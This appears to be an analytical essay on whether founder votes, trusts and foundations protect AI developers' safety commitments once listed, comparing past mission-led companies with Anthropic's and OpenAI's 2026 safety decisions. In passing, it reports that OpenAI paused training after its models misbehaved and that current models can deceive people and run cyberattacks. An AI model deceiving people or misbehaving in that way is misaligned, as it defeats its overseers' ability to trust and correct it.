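Meta gives a better idea of how a founder responds to a falling share price. Mark Zuckerberg controls the shareholder vote, so investors couldn't remove him when he spent heavily on virtual reality. In October 2022 the shares fell by 24% in one day, and by early November they were about three-quarters below the previous year's peak. Zuckerberg gave way on costs in general, cutting 11,000 jobs within days and about 10,000 more the following year. But he protected the project he believed in, and the virtual-reality division's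 operating loss rose from $13.7 billion in 2022 to $16.1 billion in 2023.

Without his votes, Zuckerberg might have lost both the project and his job, as leaders did at Etsy and Danone after investors objected. Control of the vote therefore blocks the most direct form of pressure. If Anthropic's founders were in the same position and safety was the project they believed in, it might survive a crash better than anything else in the company. If they cared more about staying at the frontier, they could treat safety testing as a cost to cut.

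### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, and no investor had a seat or a vote on it. The company had warned investors in writing that it would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors removed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

By Monday, Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, had offered to hire Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and any employees who wanted to follow them. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many had money at stake, because the investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the sale looked doubtful without Altman. Late on Tuesday the board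 agreed to take him back. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

OpenAI's directors could have kept Altman out and stayed on the board, since nobody had overruled them, but they would have been running a company with hardly any staff while its former employees built the same models at Microsoft. Helen Toner, one of the directors, reportedly told executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with its mission. That was probably correct in a formal sense, but a collapse would have achieved little if all the staff had moved to an ordinary listed company with no nonprofit above it.

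Many employees were loyal to Altman or angry with a board that barely explained itself, so the episode doesn't prove that financial interests always prevail. The directors didn't point to a dangerous model or any other specific safety problem, so nobody knows how the staff would have reacted to one. OpenAI's safety committee later delayed two models without pushback, according to its chair. Directors with formal control seem able to impose modest setbacks on a company, but much less able to impose one so large that the people they depend on would rather leave.

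A similar coalition could form at Anthropic. If the Trust's directors dismissed Amodei, the employees would have $232 billion of stock to protect, and Amazon and Google have the chips and the money to hire as many of them as they liked. The founders would also have a legal option that Altman lacked. NPR reports that the Trust can be dissolved if all seven co-founders and a majority of the voting shareholders approve. If the Class F share counts towards that majority, the founders don't need anyone else's votes, and the only real safeguard is that any one of the seven can refuse.

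### Private investors press too

OpenAI was private in November 2023, and Anthropic was private when it loosened its safety framework and signed most of its computing contracts. Much of the commercial pressure on both companies therefore came before any listing.

Private investors can in some ways press harder than public ones. There are few of them, they negotiate directly with the chief executive, and they can attach conditions to their money. SoftBank, for example, approved the last $22.5 billion of its investment in OpenAI as the company gave up its caps on investors' returns. A company that depends on private funding also has to keep raising it. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 and another $65 billion in May, and each time it had to persuade investors that it was growing fast enough to justify a higher valuation. Public shareholders paid once, and although they can sell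 their shares to each other, they can't take back the $117 billion or withhold a later instalment.

A listing adds a share price that everyone can see. If a private company delays a model, its valuation doesn't change until the next funding round, by which time the model may be out. A listed company's staff, customers and lenders see the market's reaction within minutes. They may treat a 10% fall as evidence that the decision was wrong, even though traders know far less about the model than the people who tested it. For Anthropic, the demand for profits is older than a public share price, although Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic IPO tests AI safety promises as profits loom*, calls that demand a new pressure.

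The balance could be less favourable for OpenAI. It was on course to burn $45 billion in 2026, while Anthropic took in more cash than it spent in the first half of that year. If OpenAI lists in 2027 and is still burning cash at that rate, a $60 billion offering, the minimum it was considering in 2025, would last about sixteen months. It would then have to sell more shares, borrow or cut back, and its share price would affect all three. The Foundation could still appoint every director, but they would have to weigh each costly delay knowing the company would soon need investors again.

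## What happened at earlier listed companies with a protected mission

Anthropic has been listed for only a few weeks, so a longer record has to come from other industries. Commentators tend to group Google, Etsy, Danone and Novo Nordisk together as companies that promised to serve something besides profit. Ordinary investors could force out management at Etsy and Danone but not at Google or Novo Nordisk, and that difference explains much of what happened to the four companies.

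### Google and Etsy: a mission in a letter

Google's 2004 prospectus included a letter to investors from its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. The *Founders' IPO Letter* contains the motto "Don't be evil" and says the company will do good things for the world "even if we forgo some short term gains". The founders also refused to forecast quarterly earnings. ABC News points out that the motto had no legal force.

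The voting rights described in Google's 2004 founders' letter helped Larry Page and Sergey Brin keep control after the company went public. The public bought shares with one vote each, while many existing holders had shares with ten. Page, Brin and the chief executive, Eric Schmidt, kept 37.6% of the votes, and all the executives and directors together had 61.4%. Ten years later, Fortune (2014) found that the founders still controlled Google, both formally and in practice.

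Google is a good example of what insiders with secure votes do with a promise that nobody can enforce. In 2010 it stopped censoring its Chinese search results and moved the service to Hong Kong, losing most of a huge market. In 2018, after staff protested, it chose not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025. Page and Brin still held just over half of the votes, so outside shareholders couldn't have forced the change. Anthropic's Class F share gives its founders the same freedom to keep or drop a promise.

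Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, copied Google's letter but not its voting structure. According to Quartz's *The Google founders' 2004 IPO letter has imitators even today*, Etsy's chief executive, Chad Dickerson, also told investors in 2015 that the company wouldn't provide regular quarterly forecasts. Etsy had been a certified B Corp since 2012, but it was an ordinary Delaware corporation whose shareholders could replace the board. It listed at $16 a share, which valued it at $1.78 billion, and the price soon reached about $30 before falling well below $16, according to Elvidge's article for Northeastern University.

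On 2 May 2017 Black-and-White Capital, a hedge fund that owned about 2% of Etsy's stock, called on the company to consider selling itself. The fund complained that costs had risen while sales growth slowed, according to Fortune's *Etsy Might Sell Itself If a Hedge Fund Has Its Way* (2017). Later that day Etsy announced a quarterly loss of $421,000 and said that Dickerson would leave, according to Fortune's *E-commerce Site Etsy Names New CEO as Shares Plummet 14%* (2017). By late June the company had announced plans to cut more than a fifth of its jobs.

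A fund with a 2% stake can't win a vote alone, and a board needs time to find a new chief executive, so the directors had probably lost confidence in Dickerson already. Quartz's *Etsy made mistakes from which other B Corps can learn*, an opinion piece by a supporter of B Corps, blames a flawed business model and loose spending, including $40 million on an office. Etsy's case shows how little a mission protects managers once results are poor, but it doesn't prove that investors punish companies for having a mission.

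Etsy gave up its B Corp status that November, and people often blame the activists for that too. B Lab required certified Delaware companies to become PBCs, and Etsy's deadline was December. The new chief executive, Josh Silverman, called converting "a complicated, and untested process for existing public companies" in a statement that EcommerceBytes' *Etsy Gives Up B Corp Status to Maintain Corporate Structure* prints in full. At the time, Delaware required the holders of two-thirds of the shares to approve a conversion. Silverman added that Etsy had said publicly for the past year that it wouldn't convert. If so, it may have made the decision before the hedge fund went public with its campaign.

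### Danone: a legal purpose and ordinary votes

Danone, the French food group, went further than Etsy by changing its legal status. In June 2020 about 99% of its shareholders voted to make it an *entreprise à mission*, a French form that lets a company write social and environmental aims into its articles, according to a New York Times report quoted in Econlib's *Danone and the Future of Shareholder Capitalism*. The chief executive and chairman, Emmanuel Faber, told shareholders they had "toppled the statue" of Milton Friedman, the economist who held that a company's social responsibility was to increase its profits. Danone removed Faber nine months later, according to FoodNavigator's *Danone jettisons Faber as Chairman and CEO* (2021), which also recalls the remark.

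Danone's sales had slowed during the pandemic, and its shares had done worse than those of Nestlé and Unilever. Two investment firms, Artisan Partners and Bluebell Capital, asked the board to replace Faber, the chairman and chief executive. Together they owned less than 6% of Danone, according to The Conversation's *Danone’s CEO has been ousted for being progressive*. The board removed him in March 2021. Das reports in *Danone Confirms Ousting Of Faber As Chairman And CEO After Activist Pressure* that the investors had favoured the new chairman, Gilles Schnepp.

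Neither firm had to attack Danone's mission. Bluebell said that Danone "did not manage to strike the right balance" between shareholder value and sustainability, and the business school IMD concluded that Bluebell did not object to the sustainability agenda itself. Danone kept its legal status as a mission-led company. A fund that wanted faster model releases could similarly praise an AI developer's concern for safety while complaining that it manages its launch schedule badly. Anthropic's directors, unlike Danone's, don't have to worry that other shareholders will side with the fund.

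### PBCs on the American stock market

Danone's shareholders approved the mission almost unanimously but later got rid of the person most committed to it. The same could happen at many listed American PBCs, because their shareholders elect the directors. *The “Value” of a Public Benefit Corporation* (Fisch and Solomon, 2021) found that PBCs differ little from ordinary corporations, except that they must state a social purpose.

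A PBC can add stronger protection to its charter. In *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, Dammann (2024) examined the charters of all 19 PBCs that had traded publicly by the end of 2023, leaving out one shell company with no business yet.

| Protection | PBCs that had it, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Share classes with different voting rights | 9 |
| More than a simple majority needed to drop PBC status or change the stated benefit | 4 |
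| At least one of these two | 11 |
| B Lab certification, for the company or its operating subsidiaries | 12 |
| Charter terms that make it easier to sue over the mission | 0 |

Of the 15 companies that did not require a special majority to change their PBC status, 13 required one to change other parts of the charter, so their lawyers knew how to write such a clause. Dammann thinks the lawyers' inexperience with PBC listings partly explains the omission, because companies whose law firms had handled earlier PBC listings tended to have stronger protections.

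Dammann also matched 17 of the PBCs with 340 ordinary companies of similar size that had been listed for the same length of time. In their first year as listed PBCs, the 17 had a return on assets of −17%, compared with −12% for the others. But investors valued them more highly relative to their assets, at a ratio of 3.9 compared with 3.2. Neither difference was statistically significant. These figures don't support the idea that investors pay less for a PBC, though a modest discount could easily go undetected in a sample of 17. Ten of the 19 became listed PBCs in 2021, at the height of a boom in new listings, so their later share prices would reflect that timing more than their legal form.

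Few of these companies had a mission that would cost them much money. Warby Parker donates glasses, and Lemonade, an insurer, gives some of its unclaimed premiums to charity. Veeva Systems, which makes software for drug companies, listed in 2013 as an ordinary corporation and became a PBC in 2021. As Variant's *AI Governance* points out, Veeva's charter promises to make the industries it serves "more productive". This promise seems unlikely to stop Veeva from selling a profitable product.

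There is little other evidence on how listed PBCs behave. The MPower ruling did not concern a listed company, and benefit reports are hard to study because few states make companies file them. According to the Center for Industry Self-Regulation's *Case Studies in Industry Self-Regulation* (2023), David Lucas of Syracuse University collected every report filed in Minnesota between 2016 and 2022, choosing that state because it was the only one that effectively enforced the filing requirement. All the listed PBCs in Dammann's study, however, are Delaware companies.

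Dammann found that three of the 19 companies had ended their SEC registration by the end of 2023. Companies do that when they are acquired or fail, so this count doesn't measure how many gave up their mission.

### Novo Nordisk's foundation replaces a board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28% of Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy, but has 77% of the votes, so it controls the company much as the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI. For most of Novo Nordisk's time on the stock market, this arrangement was known mainly for stability.

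In 2025 the foundation used its votes against the board. Novo Nordisk had issued several profit warnings, lost ground to Eli Lilly and changed its chief executive. The company's chair, Helge Lund, proposed adding a few new directors, but the foundation wanted "a more extensive reconfiguration", Lund said in a statement (DCAT Value Chain Insights, *Novo Nordisk’s Chair, Vice Chair, Stepping Down in Board Shake-Up*, 2025). Lund and six other directors stepped down at a shareholder meeting on 14 November (Novo Nordisk, 2025), and the foundation's own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, took over. Some investors objected that he would have too much power (BNN Bloomberg, *Novo Nordisk shareholders approve new board chair*, 2025), but they couldn't block his appointment.

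Novo Nordisk is the best evidence that a foundation with a minority of the stock can replace the leadership of a very large listed company over investors' objections. The OpenAI Foundation has a similar stake and more power, since it alone appoints the directors. But Sørensen complained that Novo Nordisk's old board had been too slow to deal with falling American sales, so the foundation used its control for the same reason an impatient investor would have. The company's new chief executive was already cutting jobs around the world.

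Fried and Reiter (2026) argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that Novo Nordisk should not reassure OpenAI's investors, because the two companies' foundations have different purposes. The Danish foundation exists to give the company a stable basis and to support medical research and humanitarian causes, so it serves its purpose by helping the company make money, whereas OpenAI's mission could require the OpenAI Foundation to give up profits. They are right about the written purposes, but the OpenAI Foundation also has to fund $25 billion of promised spending. If it came to see itself mainly as a funder of medical research, it would be more like the Danish foundation, which should worry people who care about safety more than it worries investors.

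### Hershey and the attorney general

The Hershey Company, the American chocolate maker, belongs in the same group. A charitable trust that supports a school holds about 80% of the company's votes. Fried and Reiter reject this comparison too, because the trustees' only duty is to keep the school funded. A state attorney general's actions are the part of Hershey's history most relevant to OpenAI.

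In July 2002 the trustees announced that they wanted to sell the Hershey company so that the school's money wouldn't all depend on chocolate. The share price rose by about a quarter. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, went to court to protect the town of Hershey and its jobs. He won a temporary order blocking the sale, and the trustees dropped it in September, although Wrigley had offered $12.5 billion. The law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff later estimated that blocking the sale had cost shareholders about $2.7 billion.

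Attorney General Fisher went to court against the charity that controlled a listed company and won within weeks, despite a large loss to investors. This makes it less likely that California or Delaware would hold back from intervening at OpenAI just because pension funds own its stock. But Fisher was defending local jobs, not the school's finances, so an attorney general might also intervene at OpenAI for reasons that have little to do with AI safety.

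### Do foundation-owned companies look further ahead?

Denmark has enough foundation-owned companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the shipping group Maersk, for statistical studies. Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School and colleagues have found that such companies replace their managers less often, borrow less and survive longer than others. Earlier work by Thomsen and Caspar Rose found that those listed in Copenhagen did about as well financially as companies with other owners. This surprised economists because nobody at a foundation gets rich when the company does well.

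Thomsen and Henry Hansmann of Yale then compared the foundations with each other, using data on 113 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008. Companies performed better when the foundation kept some distance from them, for example by having different people on the two boards. By that standard, OpenAI's largely overlapping boards are a bad arrangement. Novo Nordisk also moved toward overlap when Sørensen became chair of both its boards.

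All these studies measure survival, borrowing or profit. Owners who don't need cash next quarter could afford to delay a product for safety, but nobody has measured whether Danish foundations make their companies do so.

### Newspapers with insulated votes

Anthropic's founders resemble newspaper families more than Danish foundations. The New York Times Company has sold shares to the public since 1969, but its public shareholders elect only about 30% of the directors. The Ochs-Sulzberger family elects the rest through a separate class of stock, most of it in a trust. The trustees must vote against any sale of the company unless they decide that a sale would better serve the trust's main aim of keeping the paper independent and devoted to the public welfare.

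Investors tested this arrangement when newspaper profits collapsed. Hassan Elmasry, a fund manager at Morgan Stanley, campaigned to end the family's special votes. In April 2007 holders of 42% of the public shares withheld their support from the directors they were allowed to elect. The family kept its special votes, and Morgan Stanley sold its stake that autumn. Two hedge funds won board seats the following year, but only because the company agreed. The family's votes defeated the shareholders but didn't protect the company from high borrowing costs. In 2009 the company stopped paying a dividend and borrowed $250 million from the Mexican billionaire Carlos Slim at about 14% interest.

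In 2004 Google's founders cited The New York Times Company, The Washington Post Company and Dow Jones as evidence that special voting shares protect a mission. Only the Times's family still controls its newspaper. In 2007 Rupert Murdoch offered $60 a share for Dow Jones, publisher of The Wall Street Journal, about 65% more than the market price. The Bancroft family held most of the votes and at first refused, but enough members changed their minds for the sale to go through. In 2013 The Washington Post Company sold its newspaper to Jeff Bezos. Special voting shares let their holders block a sale, but the holders can still decide to sell. Anthropic's founders could be tempted to sell too, as the Bancrofts were, although their pledges to give away most of their stock should weaken the temptation.

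The Post also provides the best example of a risky decision made during a listing. The company sold shares to the public on 15 June 1971. Within three days the paper began publishing stories from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although a court had just ordered the Times to stop. The company could have lost its television licences if convicted of a crime. Katharine Graham, whose family held the controlling votes, approved publication anyway. A board that answered to the new shareholders might well have waited.

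### Ben & Jerry's independent board

None of these companies gave power over the business to people who held no shares and had no duty to make money for anyone. Fried and Reiter know of only one company that did so before OpenAI and Anthropic. Ben & Jerry's listed in 1984 with special votes for its two founders. By 1999 its shares had fallen by nearly half from their peak, and in 2000 the founders sold it to Unilever, a much larger listed company.

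As part of the deal, Unilever accepted a separate board for Ben & Jerry's. Nine of its eleven members chose their own successors, as Anthropic's trustees do, and Unilever couldn't remove them. They were in charge of the social mission and the "integrity" of the brand, while Unilever appointed the chief executive and ran everything else. The arrangement worked for about twenty years. In 2008, by the board's account, its objections stopped the closure of a Vermont factory.

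In July 2021 the board had Ben & Jerry's announce that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied territories. At least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever stock. In June 2022 Unilever gave the local licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories. Unilever spun off its ice cream business in 2025. Fried and Reiter conclude that the board hurt investors and brought about the opposite of what it wanted.

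The second half of that conclusion is convincing. The damage to investors is harder to measure. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the announcement, but it also published disappointing results that week. Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes covered in the paper.

Anthropic's Trust is in a much stronger position than the Ben & Jerry's board. Unilever could sell Ben & Jerry's Israeli business without the board's consent because Unilever controlled everything outside the board's narrow remit. The Trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, who would have to approve a comparable deal. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is closer to the Ben & Jerry's board, since it can stop the company only on "safety and security" matters. Unilever and the Ben & Jerry's board spent years fighting over what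 counted as part of the social mission, and OpenAI could have the same fight over what counts as safety.

### How far the comparisons carry

The controlling bodies differ a good deal in how much money they lose when the company does badly:

| Who has control | Share of the stock | Power over the board |
|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk Foundation | about 28% | 77% of the votes |
| Hershey's school trust | more than a quarter | about 80% of the votes |
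| The Times's family | under 20% | elects about 70% of the directors |
| OpenAI Foundation | about 22% (estimate) | appoints every director |
| Anthropic's founders | about 10% | decide three of seven seats |
| Anthropic's Trust | none | elects four of seven directors |

The Trust has no close equivalent among the long-lived cases. Unlike Danish foundations and newspaper families, its trustees have no financial reason to notice when managers are failing.

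None of the older companies had a mission that could require it to stop selling its main product. The Post was brave to publish the Pentagon Papers, but publishing was its business. Google left one country, and Ben & Jerry's tried to leave one small territory. The pharmacy chain CVS may have come closest when it stopped selling cigarettes in 2014 and gave up about $2 billion a year, but that was less than 2% of its sales, and CVS was an ordinary corporation with no protected mission. Anthropic or OpenAI would give up far more if it withheld a flagship model for a year.

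After its first day of trading, Anthropic was worth nearly a thousand times as much as Etsy was at its offer price. A company of that size can resist a small hedge fund more easily, but it also has far larger expenses.

Companies that adopt these structures already differed from others, so comparing the two groups can't separate the effect of the structure from the effect of those differences. A Danish founder usually gives a company to a foundation after it has become successful, so it was already likely to survive. The same problem affects the strong returns on founder-controlled stock. Companies also seem most willing to become PBCs when the mission costs them little, as at Veeva. If most companies with these structures chose a mission they could easily afford, their record probably makes the protections look more reliable than they would be at an AI developer whose mission became expensive.

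## Safety decisions made in 2026 with a listing in view

An AI developer's mission costs it money when it requires the company to slow down, and both companies slowed some of their work in 2026. In February Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training under certain conditions. In November, eleven days after its shares began trading, it postponed a training run without being ordered to. OpenAI halted parts of its training after its models misbehaved, and postponed its listing. Both companies were preparing to sell shares for most of that time, but the listings don't explain everything they did. Rivals, accidents and private investors also put pressure on them, and would have done so without a listing.

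### Rules, policies and intentions

A safety commitment is a developer's public promise to do or not do something in order to make its models less dangerous. Its value depends on who can change it and what happens if the developer breaks it.

| Kind of commitment | Example | Who can change it | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding rule | California's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk | The legislature | A fine of up to $1 million per violation |
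| Revisable policy | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | The company | Lost trust, and possibly a fine while the policy is in force |
| Statement of intent | Dario Amodei's remark that Anthropic would stop if it decided that nobody could build AI safely | The speaker | Lost trust |

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so even a revisable policy binds a company until the company changes it. In May, OpenAI (2026) put the practices that the law covers into a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and left those that go further in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI promises to update the new document as its processes and legal duties change. Under the law, a developer can replace a rule it finds inconvenient if it publishes its reasons within 30 days.

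### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted models into levels by how dangerous they were and listed the safeguards each level required. Anthropic promised that if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle, it would stop training more powerful ones until the safeguards caught up. The promise didn't depend on what other developers did.

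Anthropic dropped that promise in the third version, published on 24 February 2026. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It has a public roadmap of safety goals, which it calls nonbinding, and has committed to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It would still consider a delay if it believed it was leading the race and the risk of a catastrophe was significant.

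Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, told TIME magazine that it made little sense for the company to restrict itself while competitors moved ahead, and that stopping alone wouldn't help anyone. Anthropic also argued that it often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that it couldn't reach the highest levels of security without help from governments.

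Kaplan's argument describes a prisoner's dilemma, the term used in the title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if all of them held back, but each does better by going ahead whatever the others do. A developer that stops alone loses customers and staff, and someone else builds the dangerous model anyway. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it was just as sound in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. A promise to stop is useful mainly when stopping would hurt the developer, and Anthropic withdrew this one as the potential harm to its business was growing.

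Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, had read a draft and gave TIME a more sympathetic criticism. He thought the change showed that methods for measuring risk were falling behind the models. He also worried that, without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

The new policy came out twelve weeks after the first reports that Anthropic was preparing to list. If those preparations caused the change, one would expect Anthropic's lawyers to have weakened its precise promises, since investors can sue over false ones, and developers with no listing in view to have kept theirs. The word "nonbinding" fits the first expectation quite well, but the risk reports don't. Each report makes factual claims about safety that could later prove misleading, and a lawyer worried about shareholder suits would be unlikely to have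 asked for several a year.

The second expectation fails. Anthropic had already replaced numerical limits with looser ones in October 2024. In April 2025, six months before Reuters reported its listing plans, OpenAI gave itself permission to relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones. Competition can explain all of these changes. Money may also have influenced the February change, but Anthropic was raising $30 billion from private investors that month, so an investor who disliked the old promise could have objected without a listing. Only drafts and messages from that winter could show whether the planned listing made any difference.

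### Slowing down, but not alone

For most of the year Anthropic maintained that slowing AI development was the whole industry's responsibility. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* describes the company's proposal for a global mechanism to slow or pause development, loosely modelled on nuclear missile treaties. All the leading developers would have to join and show that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, didn't believe the proposal was genuine and thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead".

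When OpenAI announced a pause in August, Anthropic saw no need for one, saying its safeguards already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that had made OpenAI stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, Anthropic had made some temporary changes to its pace. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Fortune (2026) that these were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than ad hoc decisions by each company.

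On 12 September, Amodei (2026) set out a fuller position in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that a slowdown would have been pointless in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous one would behave. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so he thought researchers could now use an extra year or two well. Under his three-step plan, each developer would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, developers in democratic countries would agree on limits, and governments would then try to reach agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

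On Mowshowitz's reading, the prospectus of 26 October took the same position. If Anthropic had toned down its safety plans for investors, the filing would probably have promised less than the essay, but on this point it didn't. This is only mild evidence against pressure from the listing, because the company had filed its draft papers in June and Amodei wrote the essay knowing that investors would read it. However, the February policy used the same reasoning, so the company's position at least predates both documents.

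### The announcement of 30 November

Five weeks after the filing, Anthropic did slow down alone. Amodei announced three measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

In the best-known decision, Anthropic moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. Anthropic wants to use the time to improve the model's alignment and make its weights harder to steal. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copied them could run the model without Anthropic's safeguards. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January.

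Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Eadicicco (2026) reported this as the main news in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The release pause could easily cost more than the training delay in the short run, because a finished model brings in little money until it is released, while one that hasn't begun training wouldn't have earned anything for months anyway.

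Under the third measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research on making later models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Amodei wants a law that would initially set the wait at 60 to 90 days, and he calls Anthropic's shorter wait an experiment.

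In 2023 Anthropic promised to hold back its next model until the safeguards were good enough, a promise it dropped in February. The training delay resembles such a pause, but this time Anthropic chose the standard, the start date and the length itself. It would not have broken any promise if it had gone ahead in November. Adler's complaint about unpredictable pauses therefore applies to this one too, even if Anthropic's reasons for it are sincere.

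### How much the delay delays

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race whose American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thought the model slightly understated the effect. The estimate is low because Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, so the company will probably have better methods when the run starts.

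Lifland thought more of the 14-day wait:

| Measure | Researcher-level AI arrives later by | AI for nearly all office work arrives later by |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait required by law from January 2027 | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very wide ranges. "Researcher-level" here means AI that could fully automate AI research. Lifland wants much more than either measure. He wants an early pause in AI research and an international agreement, because he thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years.

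Amodei and Lifland can both be right. A six-week delay might take away much of Anthropic's lead over a competitor and still hardly change when the world gets dangerous models. But the estimate of 2 to 3 days doesn't account for the security work that Anthropic says the delay is for. If engineers finish securing the weights before the new model exists instead of after, the public is safer even if the model's abilities arrive on nearly the same date.

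Some readers doubted that the delay was real. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have moved its chips to the later stages of training anyway. If so, the delay would cost Anthropic almost nothing. Anthropic has to pay for the chips it has reserved whether or not it uses them, so it has a strong incentive to find other work for them.

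Another commenter replied that such a public claim would invite a whistleblower if it were false. The staff transfers are better evidence that Anthropic is giving something up. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. People who can build frontier models are scarce, and they can't do both jobs at once. The outside evaluators Anthropic has begun to let in could check whether the training run was really ready to start in November.

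### Did the listing matter to the delay?

Anthropic delayed a model for safety within two weeks of listing, although critics of the listing had predicted that a public company would hesitate to do so. The listing may still have limited its response. Without public shareholders, Anthropic might have waited three months, or stopped its research as well as the training run. Nobody outside the company knows what the alternatives were.

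The timing of the announcement also has more than one possible explanation. The run was due to start in November, the shares went on sale on the 19th, and Amodei wrote only that the decision to delay was recent. If the leaders made that decision before the 19th and kept quiet until they had the money, the listing affected what they told the public and when, though not necessarily what they did. If they decided in the last week of November, they had no decision to disclose before the sale.

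The listing might even have encouraged the delay. Anthropic had just raised enough money to wait, and it had a reputation to repair. Days before the listing, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and several well-known safety researchers had broken with the company. Amodei's theory of a "race to the top" is that responsible conduct attracts staff and customers, which pushes rivals to copy it. On that theory, a delay can be good for business, so commercial interest could explain it without altruism or fear.

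Competition with rivals may explain the delay better than shareholder pressure does. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that safety problems had already slowed OpenAI by a similar amount that autumn. A delay does much less competitive harm when the main competitor has lost the same few weeks. This fits the reasoning Anthropic gave in February, when it was private, and would apply equally if it had stayed private. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't, and that events sometimes leave it little choice in ways outsiders can't easily see, which is a reason for caution about reading motives into such decisions.

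### Why the shares rose

Anthropic's shares jumped on the day of the announcement, which seems to contradict the idea that investors punish caution. The days around it make the jump harder to interpret:

| Time | Share price | Change from previous close |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 25 November, close | about $83 | |
| Friday 27 November, close | about $92 | +11.0% |
| Monday 30 November, open | about $98 | +7% |
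| Monday 30 November, close | $106.45 | +15.9% |

Friday's rise came before the announcement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026) links it only to a strong day for the whole market, with the Nasdaq up 2.3%. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) reports a smaller Nasdaq gain of 1.45% on Monday, so general optimism accounts for only a small part of Monday's jump.

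Amodei's essay was out before trading began, so the opening price should have reflected investors' first reaction to it. More than half of the day's gain came later. That could mean that investors slowly warmed to the delay, but rumours were also circulating that Anthropic's November sales had beaten expectations, according to 金融界's *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026), a Chinese market report. The report also cites an analyst, Jeff Pu, who expected annualised revenue to have grown by about 10% in November from $81 billion at the end of October.

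Anthropic's discoveries about encryption became news on the same day. Cybersecurity shares soared, with Cloudflare up 11.9% and Palo Alto Networks up 10.1%, according to the South Korean report *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026). Investors may have taken the discoveries as proof of how capable Anthropic's unreleased models were. Alphabet's 7.4% gain doesn't settle the matter, because Google both competes with Anthropic and owns part of it. Its parent's shares could have risen because Anthropic had slowed down or because Anthropic had become more valuable.

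Researchers usually isolate the effect of one piece of news by comparing the stock's movement that day with its normal swings. Anthropic had only six earlier days of trading for comparison. The shares had risen 17% on the first day, dropped about 8% on the second, fallen below the offer price and jumped 11%. Swings this large can easily hide an effect of one or two percent in either direction.

The direct cost of the delay was probably far smaller than that. In the earlier example, six weeks without a new model cost about $780 million in sales, less than 0.1% of Anthropic's market value. Investors would have had reason to sell only if they thought Anthropic could lose its position as a leading AI developer in six weeks.

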